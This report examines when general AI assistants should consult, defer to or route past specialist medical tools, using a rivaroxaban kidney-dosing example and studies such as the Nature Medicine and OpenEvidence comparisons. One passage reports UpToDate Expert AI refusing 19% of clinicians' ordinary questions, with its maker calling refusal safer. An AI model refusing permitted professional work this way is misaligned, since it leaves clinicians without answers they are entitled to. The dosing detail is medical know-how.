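# When general-purpose AI assistants should route questions to specialist tools or defer to them

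## What it means for an assistant to route a question or defer to a tool

General-purpose AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude answer questions on any subject. Most can also call narrower systems, such as calculators, drug databases, programs that classify medical images, and other language models. This report calls the general model the generalist assistant and the narrower systems specialist tools. Routing means sending a question, or part of it, to a specialist tool, another model or a person. The assistant consults a tool when it weighs the tool's result against its own answer, and defers to the tool when it adopts the result in place of its own answer.

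Suppose a 78-year-old woman asks an assistant whether 20 mg a day is the right dose of her blood thinner, rivaroxaban. She has atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that raises the risk of stroke. She weighs 62 kg and is 160 cm tall. Her creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys remove, was 1.0 mg/dL at her last blood test.

Under the US label, the FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information* for the drug, the answer depends on creatinine clearance, an estimate of how fast the kidneys filter. The dose is 20 mg if clearance is above 50 mL/min and 15 mg if it is 50 or below, and the calculation must use actual body weight. The usual formula is Cockcroft-Gault, from 1976:

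clearance = (140 − age) × weight in kg ÷ (72 × creatinine in mg/dL), × 0.85 for women

For this patient that comes to 62 × 62 ÷ 72 × 0.85, or 45 mL/min, so the label dose is 15 mg. But her laboratory report probably shows a different number, because laboratories routinely print an estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR). The current eGFR equation, 2021 CKD-EPI, gives her 58. Anyone who compares that 58 with the cut-off of 50 will tell her that 20 mg is fine.

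The assistant has four options. It can answer alone, recalling the cut-off and the formula and doing the calculation in text. It may well get this one right, but nothing checks the result. It can consult a calculator, compare the returned value of 45 with its own working and the laboratory's 58, and explain why the calculator's and laboratory's numbers differ. It can defer by passing on whatever dose a dosing tool returns. Or it can send her to a pharmacist or the doctor who prescribed the drug.

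In this case, one specific reason to involve a doctor is that a calculator can't order a blood test. NIDDK's *Determining Drug Dosing in Adults with Chronic Kidney Disease*, guidance from the US kidney institute, suggests a more accurate equation when a patient is close to a dosing cut-off, and that equation needs a second blood marker, cystatin C. The assistant can also combine courses of action. A sensible assistant would do the calculation, tell her that the dose looks high by the label, and ask her to speak to her prescriber before changing anything.

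Deferring is hard here because experts disagree about which calculator to use. Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, tells prescribers to use Cockcroft-Gault for adults on this class of blood thinner, although its *Prescribing medicines in renal impairment* recommends eGFR for most drugs and most adults of average build. The manufacturer, Johnson & Johnson, has no specific dosing recommendations based on filtration rate. But in June 2026 five US pharmacy organisations backed a move from Cockcroft-Gault to the 2021 eGFR equation, adjusted for body size, for medication decisions in adults, in a consensus statement from the National Kidney Foundation (2026). Their case is serious because Cockcroft and Gault worked from 249 white men and estimated the adjustment for women, and laboratories have since changed how they measure creatinine. Adjusted for body size, our patient's eGFR is about 55,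 still on the other side of the cut-off.

NIDDK cites a 2009 simulation study in which the choice of equation made little difference to the recommended dose for most patients and most of the drugs tested. It does make a difference for this patient, and an assistant that defers to "the kidney calculator" has taken a side in the dispute over which equation to use without mentioning it.

### The tool-calling loop

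Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes how Claude uses tools. A developer writes a description of each tool that gives its name, its purpose and the inputs it needs. The application sends these descriptions to the model along with the user's message. The model either answers or returns a structured request that names a tool and fills in the inputs. The application, rather than the model, runs the tool and sends the whole conversation back with the result added. The model then answers or makes another request. For a few tools, such as web search, Anthropic runs the code on its own servers, and the developer usually sees the calls only once they are complete.

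So the model has the tool's description and the tool's result, and never the code between them. An error can enter at each stage.

The error can be in the tool's description. *Skill Retrieval Augmentation for Agentic AI* (2026) reproduces a language model's draft description of a Cockcroft-Gault tool. Its first step is to compute *ideal* body weight from height and sex, but the rivaroxaban label requires actual weight. This doesn't change our patient's dose, because her ideal weight of 52 kg gives a clearance of 38 and her actual weight gives 45, and both mean 15 mg. If she weighed 80 kg, her actual weight would give 59 and the full dose, but her ideal weight would still give 38, so she would wrongly get the reduced dose even though the arithmetic was correct. Clinicians and institutions also differ over which weight to enter, and their results vary as a result, according to the National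 Kidney Foundation's *Cockcroft-Gault Equation for Estimating Creatinine Clearance*.

The model must then decide whether to call a tool at all. Anthropic advises developers that tool use does not suit questions a model can answer from training alone, including general knowledge questions. That is reasonable advice, but a model could mistake a dosing rule for general knowledge. In *MedMCP-Calc*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models 118 clinical scenarios along with a patient database, web search and a program for running calculations, and found the models markedly reluctant to use the tools for arithmetic. Newer models have since replaced the ones they tested, which included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, so the finding is better evidence of where the tool-use loop fails than of how often it fails today. Developers can also make this decision themselves. Anthropic's *Choosing a model*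 covers settings that let the model decide, require a call or forbid one, though the settings that require a call do not work with the model's extended thinking.

The model must then pick the right tool, and people rarely name the calculator they need. In one example from *MedCalc-Pro* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2026), the request is to assess a patient's risk of stroke and of bleeding before treatment with a blood thinner, and the correct response is to run two separate scores. The paper's comparison included an older system that looked up formulas by searching text. It did tolerably when the question named the calculator, but it found no valid tool on a harder set of tasks, where the question gave only a clinical goal and one calculator depended on another's output.

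Mistakes are easiest to overlook when the assistant writes the inputs. Suppose our patient gives her weight as 137 pounds and the assistant enters 137 in a field that expects kilograms. The calculator returns a clearance of 100 mL/min, which looks unremarkable, triggers no error message, and supports the 20 mg dose. Zhao and colleagues built a series of checks for such cases. The first four test whether every input is present, has the right type, is among the permitted options, and has the correct unit. The last compares the inputs with the patient's record. If the assistant has labelled the 137 as kilograms, the first four checks may all pass, and only the comparison with what she wrote will catch the mistake.

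The final stage is using the result. When one calculation feeds another, early mistakes carry over into later steps. Zhao and colleagues' system beat its strongest rival by 32% on the intermediate calculations but by only 15% on the final ones. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *How Well Can Modern LLMs Act as Agent Cores in Radiology Environments?*, isolated this stage by simulating the tools, so that a faulty tool could not cause a failure. In the current version of their benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept producing sensible plans as the number of available tools grew from about a dozen to 169, with tool sequences that stayed roughly one edit away from the reference. But its rate of completed execution fell from 0.856 to 0.425. Models passed the wrong intermediate output to the next tool, or had the right output but based the answer on a different one. A plausible plan is therefore weak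 evidence that the final answer is sound.

### Kinds of specialist tool

The word "tool" covers systems that fail in different ways. Fixed rules and calculators return the same output for the same input, so when one misleads, the fault usually lies in the choice of calculator, the inputs, or the research behind the formula. There are many such calculators. Zhu and colleagues collected 1,970 entries from three popular medical websites and had 1,173 after removing duplicates.

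Reference databases, such as collections of drug labels or guidelines, return text written for a general case. The text can be out of date, and two authorities can disagree, as the kidney example shows. The assistant still has to apply the text to the patient.

Narrow predictive models take an image or a signal, such as a chest X-ray or a heart tracing, and return an estimate. They are more reliable when the case resembles their training data. In *Picking the Right Specialist*, Saha, Strong and colleagues (2026) assembled 55 models for chest X-rays, 17 of them for detecting disease, and found that the best model varied from image to image. Some models had not been trained on the condition in question. In the researchers' set-up, such a model returns a constant, meaningless score, which their selection system screens out. An assistant without that screen could mistake the score for a finding.

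A tool can also be a language model. The AI company Cohere lists "another LLM" among its examples of tools, beside search engines and databases, and several developers have trained language models specifically for medicine. This kind of tool overlaps with the previous one, since many of Saha and colleagues' 55 are models that write text about images. In practice, a specialist language model differs from other tools because it replies in fluent prose, with few outward signs of a mistake. It was probably trained on much of the same text as the assistant, so it may make the same mistakes.

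People are the slowest specialists, but only they can find out something that nobody has yet recorded. Handing a case to a person works best when the assistant can state what is missing. When Zheng and colleagues removed a tool that a task required, models noticed that the task was impossible more often than they could identify what was missing.

### Tool calls and routers

In everything described so far, the same model requests a tool, receives the result and writes the answer. A router, by contrast, is a separate component that selects a model before any answer is written. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes one that chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model based on the type and complexity of the conversation, the need for tools and any explicit request to think hard. OpenAI trained it continuously on signals such as users switching models by hand.

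Routers can choose a model for safety reasons as well as for a question's difficulty. In September 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that ChatGPT had begun testing a system that routed individual sensitive and emotional messages to a model better suited to them (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). The destination can change quickly. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* report that conversations with signs of acute distress went first to reasoning models and then, from October 2025, to an updated version of the fast model.

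ChatGPT now leaves more of this choice to the user. The Decoder reported in 2026 that many people had found the router opaque and that OpenAI had moved automatic switching into a settings menu. As of December 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* tells users to choose a model and a thinking level themselves, and keeps automatic extra thinking as a setting for business accounts. OpenAI notes that on the Plus and Pro plans, the fast option does not switch to extra thinking for a complex request, even if the user asks it to think harder. ChatGPT may still automatically move people who reach a usage limit to another model. Our patient could therefore get her answer from a different model only because she had reached her limit.

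When an assistant calls a tool, evaluators can sometimes compare two opinions, the assistant's and the tool's, but a router normally gives them only one.

### Discordance, missed calls and shared errors

Discordance is a difference between two opinions on the same case, and it is major if it would change care. Clearances of 38 and 45 are discordant, but both lead to a 15 mg dose. Clearances of 45 and 58 are a major discordance because they lead to different doses.

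A missed call occurs when the assistant fails to route a question it should have routed. The answer may still be right, so missed calls are hard to spot from answers alone. A commission error occurs when the assistant has the correct answer but gives it up because a tool or adviser supplied a wrong one. If the assistant had worked out 15 mg for our patient, then received the clearance of 100 from the mistyped weight and switched to 20 mg, the tool call would have caused a commission error.

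In a shared error, the assistant and the tool get a case wrong in the same way. Suppose the assistant compares the laboratory's 58 with the label's cut-off, and the dosing tool, built around eGFR, does the same. Both return 20 mg. That dose is wrong according to the label, but a system that checks only cases where the two disagree will miss the error. Finding such errors requires a reference standard, meaning later or better evidence that shows which opinion was right. For kidney function, that could be a direct measurement of filtration, which would show how well her kidneys work but not, by itself, which dose protects her best.

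Most of the evidence on routing and deferring comes from medicine, because doctors have asked for second opinions and hospitals have run decision-support software for decades, and because surgery or follow-up often reveals who was right. The comparison with AI tools is imperfect, mainly because a specialist who receives an odd referral can examine the patient, ask what else she takes and order another test, while a tool has only the information the assistant sends. A pharmacist who met our patient, for example, would know at once that she does not weigh 137 kg.

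## Comparing specialist tools with general-purpose models on each kind of question

Deferring to a tool makes sense only when the tool is more likely than the assistant to be right about the question. A tool sold as "specialist" may not meet that condition. A specialist medical product may be a model that a hospital trained on its own records, or a general language model with a search engine and careful instructions, and the company selling it often keeps the design secret. The products therefore have to be tested. Two research teams tested such products in 2026 and got opposite results, partly because they used different questions.

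### The *Nature Medicine* comparison

Krithik Vishwanath and colleagues at NYU Langone Health and the University of Texas at Austin published *General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks* in *Nature Medicine* on 12 June 2026. They compared two products that doctors use at work, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The three general-purpose models all had web search turned on. OpenEvidence searches the medical literature and answers with references. UpToDate Expert AI comes from Wolters Kluwer, which publishes the reference work UpToDate.

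The comparison used three sets of questions. The first was 500 items from MedQA, a collection of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The second was 500 items from HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark that scores free-text answers against criteria written by doctors. The third was a new set of 100 questions that clinicians at NYU Langone had typed into the hospital's private version of GPT during ordinary work. Twelve US clinicians rated the answers to this third set from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, without knowing which system had written each answer. Three of them rated each answer. The team also included Google's AI Overview, the summary that appears above search results, for this third set.

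These are the scores, as reported by Dennstädt, in *Medicine*, an article on the German technology site heise:

| System | MedQA (% correct) | HealthBench (out of 100) | Clinicians' rating (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4 | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2 | 88.0 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2 | 77.0 | 3.52 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6 | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4 | 61.3 | 3.17 |
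| Google AI Overview | – | – | 3.27 |

The general models did better on all three evaluations, but by very different amounts. Claude beat OpenEvidence by three questions out of 500 on MedQA and by more than 14 points on HealthBench. Clinicians rated the general models roughly a third of a point higher than the clinical tools, which did about as well as Google's free summary.

The journal's *Peer Review File*, which contains the referees' reports and the researchers' replies, adds that all 12 clinicians ranked the general models above the clinical tools. They agreed much less about individual answers. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was only 0.10 to 0.20, although most disagreements were between neighbouring scores. The ratings are therefore decent evidence of how the systems compare on average, but they are a poor guide to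 which one to believe on a particular question.

UpToDate refused to answer 19% of the clinicians' questions, while OpenEvidence and the general models refused 1–3% and Google's summary 6%. Wolters Kluwer's chief medical officer replied that refusing a risky or underspecified question may be the safer behaviour, according to The Medical Republic's *Ouch:LLMs start beating the doctor grade knowledge bots*. That could be true, and checking whether the other systems went wrong on the questions UpToDate refused would test it. A refusal is less of a problem for an assistant than for a doctor, because the assistant can fall back on its own answer or send the user to a person. Its builder should therefore care most about how often the tool is right when it answers.

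The raters also flagged harmful content and hallucinations (invented facts), and the systems did not differ significantly on either (P = 0.55 and P = 0.42). This is weak reassurance because 100 questions are too few to detect rare dangers. A system that gave no harmful answers in 100 could still have a true rate of about 3%. A flag for harmful content may also miss an answer whose fault is an omission. When the team later sorted the raters' written comments on low-scoring answers, they counted 33 mentions of missing safety-critical information, 12 of them about OpenEvidence and two about Gemini. These counts are rough because comments were optional and the team devised the categories afterwards. The Medical Republic reported OpenEvidence's total across all categories as "52 flagged errors", but one comment could count under several categories.

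### Objections and replies

The most obvious objection is contamination. MedQA and HealthBench are public, so their questions and answers may have been in the general models' training data. Vishwanath's team replied that the 100 clinician questions had never been public and produced the same gap between general models and clinical tools. That is a good reply, but much of the argument then depends on 100 questions from one hospital.

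The study's first version, *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), covered only the two public benchmarks and older models. The grading of HealthBench was another problem. A referee pointed out that the only grader was GPT-4.1, so an OpenAI model was marking another OpenAI model on an OpenAI benchmark. The team switched to a majority vote among GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, the three general models under test. They conceded that this could still bias the scores and agreed with the referee that the clinicians' ratings should be the main evidence.

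The researchers also tested the two groups of systems differently. They typed questions into the clinical tools' websites by hand, because those tools had no public programming interface (API), and queried the general models through APIs. A website can add hidden instructions or cut an answer short. The *Peer Review File* dates some of the clinical tools' benchmark answers to between September and November 2025, while the general models' answers date from February 2026. Both groups answered in the same month only on the 100 clinician questions.

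Spichak (2026), in *Generalist Versus Specialist*, a news article in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, reports that OpenEvidence accused the researchers of an undisclosed conflict of interest. The company said they had asked for API access to support a competing in-house medical AI, and that the paper "coincidentally appeared" after the company declined. OpenEvidence asked the journal for a retraction and a public apology. Eric Oermann, who led the work, replied that the team stood by its results and had disclosed its interests as the hospital and journal required.

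The allegation does not change any of the scores. The team published only a sample of the 100 clinician questions, which is a more practical problem because outsiders cannot rerun the most important part of the study.

### The opposite result

Four days after the *Nature Medicine* article appeared, OpenEvidence began emailing 12,000 US physicians to recruit raters for another comparison. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, a preprint by Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), reports the results. It compared OpenEvidence with GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, again with web search on. The 620 questions were ones physicians had asked OpenEvidence in the week of 7–14 June, lightly reworded to protect privacy. Each of the 149 participating physicians saw pairs of unlabelled answers to questions in their own specialty and chose the better one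 on five criteria.

The main measure was the win difference:

win difference = (wins − losses) ÷ comparisons

The score runs from −100% for a system that always loses to 100% for one that always wins. OpenEvidence scored 24.7% for accuracy, compared with −1.5% for Claude, −2.1% for Gemini and −21.1% for GPT-5.5. OpenEvidence also led on clinical usefulness, completeness and ease of checking. Its largest lead, 38.8%, was for source quality.

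Physicians judged OpenEvidence more accurate than GPT-5.5 45% of the time and less accurate 15% of the time, and had no preference the other 40%. If only "much better" counts as a win, OpenEvidence's accuracy score falls from 24.7% to 9.6%. GPT-5.5 usually gave the shorter answer, and it was not behind on accuracy in the minority of comparisons where its answer was longer. But OpenEvidence kept a lead even when its answer was shorter.

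OpenEvidence helped plan the data collection, carried it out and paid the raters. None of the researchers is affiliated with the company, and Feng analysed the results without knowing which system was which. The team also released all the questions, answers and ratings so that others can check the work. The main weakness is the sample. Only 1.2% of the physicians contacted finished the survey, and those who answer an email from OpenEvidence may already like its style. OpenEvidence's lead on accuracy was smaller among physicians without an account (22.6%) than among users (33.8%), but it was still clear.

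### Why the two studies disagree

Each kind of tool did better on questions from its own users. The NYU questions came from clinicians who had chosen to ask a GPT chatbot, and those in Feng and colleagues' study came from physicians who had chosen OpenEvidence. Doctors may well ask the two different kinds of question. Adam Rodman, a physician who runs AI programmes at a Boston research centre and took no part in the *Nature Medicine* study, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence for simple lookups such as a drug dose, and a general model for a second opinion on a tricky case.

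The mix of questions in a test could determine which system scores higher. Suppose a clinical tool is right on 95% of lookups and 80% of tricky cases, while a general model is right on 90% of both. If four in five questions are lookups, the tool scores 92% overall, ahead of the general model's 90%. If four in five are tricky cases, the tool's score drops to 83%. Feng and colleagues' published examples include plenty of lookups, such as the size that separates a lung nodule from a lung mass.

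Both teams also used HealthBench and got conflicting results, so the mix of questions can't be the whole explanation. OpenEvidence trailed every general model on HealthBench in the *Nature Medicine* study, but physicians still preferred it on Feng and colleagues' sample of 187 HealthBench questions, with a win difference for accuracy of 14.1%. AI graders alone don't explain the conflicting results either. When Feng and colleagues had the three general models judge the same pairs of answers, the models generally agreed with the physicians about which system was best, although they ranked the others differently and GPT-5.5 favoured its own answers.

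The two studies also differ in scoring method, versions tested and means of access. Vishwanath's graders marked HealthBench answers one at a time against fixed criteria, while Feng's physicians compared two answers side by side. Access may matter too, as suggested by results in *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), a safety benchmark whose revised version covers 2026 models. Clinical products scored lower when testers typed cases in by hand than when they used the API, in every comparison where Wu's team had both scores. The two tests were run on different dates, so the products may have changed in between. Vishwanath's team used websites and Feng's team used the API, a difference that would push each team's results in the direction it found.

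Feng and colleagues have the better evidence on physicians' lookups because they had more raters, matched them to their specialties and published the data, but their study is less independent. Neither study used a reference standard, such as follow-up, to establish which answers were right. Physicians judged which answer looked more accurate, often quickly. The median rating in Feng and colleagues' study took about two minutes.

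For a doctor's lookup, OpenEvidence is a sensible tool to consult, but there is little evidence for simply adopting its answer. Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, examined 4,979 citations and confirmed none as fabricated. They did not test whether the cited papers supported OpenEvidence's answers, so an assistant that uses it still has to read the papers. There is even less evidence for doing so with a patient's question, because both clinical tools are meant for professionals.

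### Advice on a whole case

Doctors often need a plan for a patient, and a plan can be accurate in every line but omit an important step. Wu and colleagues built NOHARM around this problem. They started with electronic consultations at Stanford Health Care, in which a primary care doctor writes to a specialist, who advises from the patient's record. They disguised 100 of these cases, from ten specialties, and made 1,000 variants by changing details that should not affect the advice.

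For each case, three physicians independently rated a long list of possible actions from 1 to 9. A score of 7 or more means a good plan should include the action, and 3 or less means it should not. Doing something rated 1, or leaving out something rated 9, is a severe error that could seriously hurt the patient. In the overall score, a severe error counts 24 times as much as a mild one.

In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma has had a severe reaction to the cancer drug nivolumab and wants her next dose in two weeks. GPT-5.5 advised holding off on the dose, contacting her oncologist and referring her urgently to an allergist. The older Gemini 2.5 Pro advised going ahead cautiously, with a slower drip and drugs to dampen the reaction.

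Wu and colleagues tested 20 recent language models and four widely used clinical tools that search reference material before answering. Depending on the system, a doctor who followed the advice as a complete plan could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, compared with 37% for doing nothing. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors, which is a good reason not to rely on the harmful-content flags in the *Nature Medicine* study.

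The four clinical tools had the lowest error rates. As a group, they beat the four best general models under every set of instructions, and their performance fell less when the details of a case changed. The size of the advantage between any given pair of systems is less clear. A *Nature Medicine* referee who had read the December 2025 version of the benchmark said that a specialist model's lead over the best general one was very narrow.

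Part of the clinical tools' advantage may also be easy to copy with better instructions. Asking for a complete plan raised the general models' scores and lowered the clinical tools' scores. Wu and colleagues suggest this is probably because the clinical tools already have instructions tailored to medicine. The clinical tools still scored higher, but developers should try giving a general model better instructions before paying for a specialist tool.

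The harm figures come from an AI grader's marking of the answers, not from injuries to patients. The grader agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other, but it was strict and often counted a step as an omission when the answer implied it without stating it. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might add without prompting. The comparison between systems is more reliable, because the same grader marked them all and there is no obvious reason to expect a grader that is itself a general model to favour the clinical tools.

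NOHARM also covers using a second general model or a doctor instead of a specialist tool. Plans improved by an average of 2.6 percentage points more when models from different companies reviewed each other's work than when a model reviewed its own, but the final reviewer had to be a strong model. Wu and colleagues also had 101 generalist physicians write plans for six cases each, with randomly assigned help. Access to GPT-5.4 improved the physicians' plans, but they left out many of its good suggestions and still scored below many AI systems working alone. So sending a user to a generalist doctor may not produce a more complete written plan. The stronger reason to do it is that the doctor can examine the patient and order tests.

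### Language models trained on medical text

The clinical tools in NOHARM search for sources. The evidence is less favourable for models that have only had extra training on medical text. In *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support*, most medical models failed to beat several general ones. The exception was MedGemma-27B, one of Google's open medical models, which often came second. The researchers warn that the models also differed in size and generation, so the result does not mean that medical training is useless.

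*PsychiatryBench* separates the tasks more clearly. MedGemma beat nearly all the general models at assigning cases to specific psychiatric disorders. It scored 81.7% on management plans, while the best general models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, scored about 96% on open-ended tasks. An assistant might therefore consult a specialist model like MedGemma about the diagnostic category and write the management plan itself, though both of those general models are already old.

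### Predictions from hospital records

The comparison is different for predicting what will happen to a hospital patient, which depends on patterns in thousands of earlier records. Most of those records are private, so a general model has probably seen few of them. The predictions can also be checked against later records, which show who died or was readmitted.

*Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) favours specialisation. Its last author, Oermann, also led the *Nature Medicine* study. The team trained the small Lang1 models on 80 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from NYU Langone's records, mixed with a larger amount of internet text. They tested them on five tasks: predicting readmission within 30 days, death within 30 days, length of stay and refusal of an insurance claim, and coding a patient's other illnesses.

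The measure was AUROC, which for a yes-or-no prediction is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a patient who has the event than to one who does not. Random guessing scores 50%. Without training on the specific task, both general and specialist models did badly on everything except predicting death, with scores from 36.6% to 71.7%. After such training, Jiang and colleagues' one-billion-parameter model beat much larger ones. The model therefore needed training on the task as well as on local records.

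Later work also suggests that training on medical data improves predictions. In *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events* (2026), an open OpenAI model tuned on hospital notes slightly outperformed GPT-5. In *Evaluating Pretrained Language Semantics for Structured EHR Prediction Tasks* (2026), removing the stage of training on health records made predictions worse on all four tasks. But general knowledge of language helped too. When the researchers replaced the descriptions of medical events with bare codes, AUROC for predicting deaths in intensive care fell from 0.887 to 0.772.

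Today's general models are stronger than GPT-5 and may have closed a slight gap, but the need for local data should last longer. According to TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*, Vishwanath's team draws a similar conclusion and suggests that hospitals build models on their own data and use them alongside general ones. This matters mainly for assistants inside hospitals, because a member of the public who asks about readmission risk seldom has a record that such a model could read.

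### Images and heart tracings

Limited evidence suggests that specialised models do better than general ones on medical images. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* introduces a version of MedGemma that beat much larger general models on medical image tasks. The smallest MedGemma cost 500 times less to run than the most expensive model in the comparison. But MedGemma is itself fairly broad, so these results are only indirect evidence for using a narrow classifier that looks for one disease. Saha and colleagues found that the best narrow model for chest X-rays varies from image to image, so an assistant that always calls the same one will sometimes choose badly.

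High scores on image benchmarks may also overstate how well general models interpret images. Wu and colleagues cite earlier work in which models did well on such benchmarks without seeing the images, and confidently described pictures they had not been given. An evaluator can check for this by removing the images and seeing whether the score falls.

There are few direct comparisons between general models from 2026 and narrow models for X-rays or electrocardiograms (ECGs, tracings of the heart's electrical activity). For ECGs, the case for routing is mostly practical. A narrow model reads the raw signal, while users often give the assistant a photograph of a printout or a sentence from a report. If the assistant has only the sentence, it has nothing to send to the ECG model and should ask for the tracing or refer the user to someone who can read it.

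### Exact calculation

Calculators are the easiest case because, given the right formula and inputs, they are always right, and a general model can at best equal them. They prevent small errors that are easy to make. For the 78-year-old woman on rivaroxaban, an assistant that omits the 0.85 multiplier for women gets a clearance of 53 mL/min instead of 45. That is above the cut-off of 50, so it recommends 20 mg instead of 15 mg. A calculator with a required field for sex prevents this error.

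The useful comparison is therefore between an assistant with a calculator and the same assistant without one. Zhu and colleagues found that models were reluctant to use tools for arithmetic, which suggests that providing a calculator is not enough. A builder may do better to require the assistant to use it whenever a dose depends on a formula. The assistant should still defer to the calculator only on the arithmetic and remain responsible for the choice of equation and the inputs.

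### The evidence by kind of question

The last column of the table estimates how soon a builder should look for new evidence or repeat the test.

| Kind of question | Side the evidence favours | Strength | How fast it dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam-style medical knowledge | General models, sometimes by very little | Moderate; the questions are public and the test dates differed | Within months |
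| A doctor's lookup of published evidence | OpenEvidence, as a tool to consult | Limited; one large study with the company's involvement, and no reference standard | Within months |
| Mixed questions from a doctor's working day | Disputed; general models won on questions sent to a GPT chatbot | Weak; 100 questions from one hospital | Within months |
| A full plan for a case that needs specialist advice | Clinical tools that search for sources | Moderate; one careful benchmark, with an AI grader | Within months, especially if builders improve their instructions |
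| Assigning a psychiatric diagnosis | A medically trained model, narrowly | Weak; one benchmark with older general models | Within months |
| Predicting events from hospital records | Models trained on such records and on the task | Moderate; later records show the outcome, but the general models tested were older | Margins within a year; the need for local data more slowly |
| Medical images | Medically trained models | Limited; few direct tests against current general models | Within a year |
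| ECGs and other signals | A narrow model, if the assistant has the raw signal | Weak; mostly a practical argument | Within a year |
| Exact calculation | A calculator | Strong for the arithmetic, but not for the choice of formula or inputs | Arithmetic never; formulas when guidance changes |

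## How often second opinions disagree and who turns out to be right

An assistant that consults a tool will sometimes get an answer that differs from its own. Doctors have faced the same situation for decades, and researchers have measured how often second opinions differ from first ones in many parts of medicine. The rates range from under 1% of cases to well over half, mostly because the studies examined different kinds of cases and defined disagreement differently.

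### The main rates

One of the highest figures comes from the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group that many patients visit for a second opinion. James Naessens and colleagues studied 286 patients whom primary care providers had referred to its general internal medicine division in 2009 and 2010, and compared each referral diagnosis with the final one. The two matched in 12% of cases. The Mayo doctors refined the diagnosis in 66% and replaced it with a distinctly different one in 21%. The clinic combined the last two groups when it announced that as many as 88% of such patients go home with a new or refined diagnosis. That figure therefore includes both patients whose diagnosis became more specific, such as from "anaemia" to "iron-deficiency anaemia", and patients whose first doctor had named the wrong disease.

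When patients arrange a second opinion themselves, the second doctor more often agrees with the first. *Patient-initiated second medical consultations* (Greenfield, Shmueli and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 33 studies. In those that reported on diagnosis, the second doctor confirmed the first diagnosis in 50% to 57% of cases and changed it in 13% to 15%.

Second opinions change treatment more often than diagnosis. In a US second-opinion programme with 6,791 patients, the second doctor changed the diagnosis for 14.8% and the treatment for 37.4%, according to *Patient-driven second opinions in oncology* (Jahanzeb, 2026). Among the programme's 588 patients with cancer or blood disease, the figures were 5.1% and 27.0%. Jahanzeb also reviewed 60 publications on cancer, in which first and second opinions differed in 5% to 69% of cases. The review was not systematic and did not pool the results, so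 the range shows only the lowest and highest reported rates, and its midpoint is not a meaningful average.

In radiology, a second opinion is often a double reading, in which two radiologists read the same images. *Added value of double reading in diagnostic radiology* (Geijer and Geijer, 2018) reviewed 46 studies and found significant discrepancy rates of 0.4% to 22%. Minor discrepancies were much more common. The lowest rate came from emergency CT scans of the head, where specialists in brain imaging found four clinically significant errors in 1,081 reports. The highest came from a children's hospital that re-read images of patients referred to it.

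Geijer and Geijer judged the studies too different to combine. They cite an earlier meta-analysis of some 388,000 CT scans in adults, which found pooled rates of 7.7% for any discrepancy and 2.4% for a major one. Other researchers have mistakenly credited those rates to Geijer and Geijer, including Crone, VanZant and colleagues (2025) in *Discrepancies between community interpretations and emergency radiology re-interpretation of imaging exams*.

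### Why the rates differ so much

Doctors do not pick cases for a second opinion at random. When radiologists in Norway chose which abdominal CT scans a colleague should check, 14% of the reports had clinically important changes. When a US group reviewed a random selection of 11,222 examinations, it wanted to change only 2.7% of the reports. Both studies are in Geijer and Geijer's review. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* (Brady, 2016) puts the everyday rate of errors and discrepancies in the field at an estimated 3–5%, close to the US figure. The Mayo patients were a selected group too. A primary care doctor who is sure of a diagnosis has little reason to send the patient to a famous referral centre, so the 21% comes from patients whose own doctors probably had doubts and is not an estimate of how often primary care gets the diagnosis wrong.

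Second opinions requested by doctors do not always differ from the first opinion more often than those requested by patients. Jahanzeb describes a study of 684 prostate biopsies in which the second opinion changed the diagnosis in 41.4% of cases when the urologist had requested it and 25.0% when the patient had. But *Impact of Second Opinions in Breast Cancer Diagnostics and Treatment* (Heeg, Civil and colleagues, 2019) found similar rates at the Netherlands Cancer Institute, 42.5% when doctors had initiated the second opinion and 45.6% when patients had, although doctors had initiated only 40 of the 470 second opinions compared.

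How a study defines a discrepancy matters at least as much. Heeg and colleagues found some discrepancy in 45.3% of those 470 patients, none of whom had started treatment, and a major one in 29.1%. Most of the major discrepancies concerned treatment, such as giving drugs before surgery instead of operating first, or offering breast reconstruction straight after a mastectomy. The diagnosis changed from cancer to benign in only two patients. An earlier Dutch study, which classified discrepancies differently and included some patients without breast cancer, counted 16% as major.

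Even with an agreed definition of disagreement, the rate depends on whether you count examinations or patients. Crone and colleagues compared the original reports on 301 examinations of 135 injured patients with second readings at an Indiana trauma centre. The second reading made a major difference, defined as any change in management, to 8.6% of the examinations but 18.5% of the patients, because many patients had several examinations. In 12 of the 26 major cases, the change was another scan. Seven patients had surgery or an image-guided procedure because of the second reading.

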